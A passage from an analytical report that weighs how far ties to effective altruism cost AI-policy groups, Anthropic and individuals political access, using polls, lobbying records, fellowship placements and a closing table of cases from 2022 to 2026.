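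Officials and people close to Anthropic explained the June shutdown largely in personal terms. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes clashes between individuals and quotes a White House official who said "our hands were tied." The official called the Pentagon dispute unrelated but thought Anthropic had communicated badly both times. Personal irritation played a part in that earlier dispute too. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that defense officials were furious about Amodei's public statement on the two contract limits because they thought he was trying to look virtuous to his own employees.

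Officials cut Anthropic off in March and were looking for ways to bring it back in April. The arrival of Mythos explains that change better than the company's EA ties do. A nonprofit has nothing comparable to offer, so an official who dislikes its donors can ignore it without losing much. Anthropic's recovery is therefore poor evidence that smaller groups could regain their access as easily.

### Who has heard of effective altruism

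Most voters have never heard of effective altruism, so they cannot punish it. The tiny share of American adults who knew what it was did not change noticeably between 2024 and early 2025, according to Rethink Priorities. Only 4% claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy, and awareness of FTX had fallen by three percentage points.

Congressional staff probably know more about effective altruism than the general public does. Awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45, rose with income and education, and was even higher among graduates of elite universities. Many of the people who handle AI policy in Congress fit that description, and in their work they encounter Politico's coverage and visitors from the movement. A survey of a few hundred staffers would be far more informative about access than another national poll.

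The researchers also gave a short description of effective altruism to people who had not heard of it. Fifty-seven percent reacted positively and 7% negatively. Republicans were less favorable than Democrats, but half of them still liked the idea and only 10% disliked it. The description mentioned evidence, charity and risks from AI, but left out Bankman-Fried, the movement's politics and its support for regulating AI companies. The result suggests that Republicans don't instinctively object to the basic idea, and that opponents have to give them a reason to. Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, most among Republicans, older people and those with less education.

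These figures are now old. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the movement had drawn mainstream attention and accusations of "cult-like behaviour." More Americans have surely heard of effective altruism since Trump's officials began attacking it, but no comparable poll seems to have measured the change.

Voters can also object to a donor whose philosophy they know nothing about. During Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign in Oregon, one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds" and another suspected he was a Russian bot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. Voters would have had the same grounds to distrust any outsider with mysterious money behind him.

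### Lobbyists, witnesses and fellows

Public records show only part of a group's access. Federal lobbying reports list what a group spent, which issues it raised and whether it contacted the House, the Senate or an agency, but not which offices declined to meet. A rise in spending could mean that a group had more access or that it had to spend more to keep the access it had.

The Bull Moose Project claims that the movement hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover," the Washington Examiner reported in May 2026. If a group hires a Republican lobbyist because its donors put off Republican offices, the fee is a cost of the ties, even if the group loses no meetings. But companies and trade groups with no EA ties also hire lobbyists from the party in power. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, has a consultant from each party.

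Recruitment shows a similar pattern. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety set up a Frontier Security Institute and hired Jeremy Pelter, a former acting commerce secretary, to help run it (Center for AI Safety's *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president*). Its leaders also include a former staff member of the House committee on China. Opponents had spent that spring publicizing the center's role in founding Humans First. The hires suggest that experienced officials were still willing to join an organization with past EA funding. They may also help the center reach offices that would not have answered an email from Orpheus.

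Congress has kept inviting people from Anthropic to testify. Jack Clark testified to the China committee in June 2025, and Tarun Chhabra testified to the Senate after David Sacks attacked the company. But committees have their own reasons to hear from a leading AI company. To learn whether nonprofits lost invitations, someone would have to sort several years of witnesses by funder and see whether the share with EA funding fell after October 2023.

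Fellowships are the best available measure of continued access, because an office must choose a fellow and then work with them for months. By late 2025 Horizon had placed more fellows with Republican members of Congress than with Democrats, but the placements in that count are undated, so it cannot show a change over time. The Washington Examiner found two fellows whose published profiles listed work on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the agency that enforces the controls. Both received offers to stay in government. Some other fellows had published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI, so offices were not all choosing fellows with the same views.

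### Groups that asked for similar things

The Center for AI Policy and Humans First are useful to compare because they made nearly the same request. Both wanted the government to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model. The center had EA ties and few conservative allies. Humans First had an early loan from an EA-funded group, but more than 60 Trump supporters signed its letter. Neither got what it asked for, and Trump's June 2026 order made testing voluntary. The signers' loyalty to Trump did not overcome objections to the policy, which suggests the center would probably have failed even with different donors.

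By contrast, groups with and without EA ties both opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws and won in the Senate, where they only needed senators to reject a provision. The difference between the two outcomes matches the difficulty of the request much more closely than the source of anyone's money.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. The requests came in different years, and Humans First is not entirely free of EA ties. Neither comparison shows much about smaller requests, such as a change to one paragraph of a spending bill, where a staffer's opinion of the person asking may decide the outcome. A tie is more likely to hurt a group's chances with those requests than in a vote the whole industry is watching.

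### Charges, losses and other explanations

The table's last column rates how likely it is that each loss would have been smaller if the people or group involved had the same staff, budget and proposals but no EA ties.

| Case | Charge | Documented loss | Rival explanations | Confidence that EA ties mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX grantees, 2022 | They took a fraudster's money | Unpaid grants, roughly estimated at $160 million, and money returned to FTX's estate | None needed for the money; any loss of access is undocumented | High for funding, low for access |
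| Carrick Flynn, 2022 | A crypto billionaire was buying a House seat | The Democratic primary | Little campaigning, a thin voting record and an established local opponent | Moderate for the donor's money, low for the philosophy |
| Horizon and RAND, 2023–2025 | Donors secretly steered AI policy | Hostile coverage and, for RAND, a Senate inquiry; no confirmed loss of a grant or placement | Poor disclosure rules, NIST's lack of competition and RAND's work for Biden | High for the scrutiny, low for access |
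| OpenAI's directors, 2023 | Effective altruists staged a coup | Helen Toner's and Tasha McCauley's board seats | A staff revolt, investors' interests and a rushed, poorly explained firing | Low |
| Paul Christiano, 2024 | His beliefs would compromise NIST's objectivity | Bad publicity; he got the job | Doubts about testing for hypothetical risks | High for the publicity; no lost post |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | No charge from opponents clearly contributed | Closure for lack of money | Management problems and funders' doubts about its lobbying | High for dependence on EA funders, low for hostility to them |
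| Anthropic and David Sacks, 2025 | Fearmongering to win favorable rules | Worse relations with the White House | Opposition to the ban on state laws and the hiring of Biden officials | Low |
| Alex Bores, 2026 | Bankman-Fried and "doomers" backed him | A House primary, by four points | Ads about deportations, and a rival with Jerry Nadler's support and $10 million from a super PAC | Low |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | It put effective altruism above the country | An agreement worth up to $200 million and most of its classified work | Refusal of contract terms, public defiance and a feud with the White House | Low |
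| Collin Burns, 2026 | He had worked for Anthropic | The directorship of CAISI | The administration's dispute with Anthropic | Low for effective altruism, high for Anthropic |
| Humans First, 2026 | Effective altruists created a fake conservative movement | Its original cross-party form and, reportedly, any access to the White House | Differences between left and right, and a demand for mandatory approval | Moderate |
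| The September 2026 campaign | "Doomers" were disloyal to the country | No documented penalty | Competition with China, the stock market, Trump's pride and dislike of Amodei | High for the choice of target, low for access |
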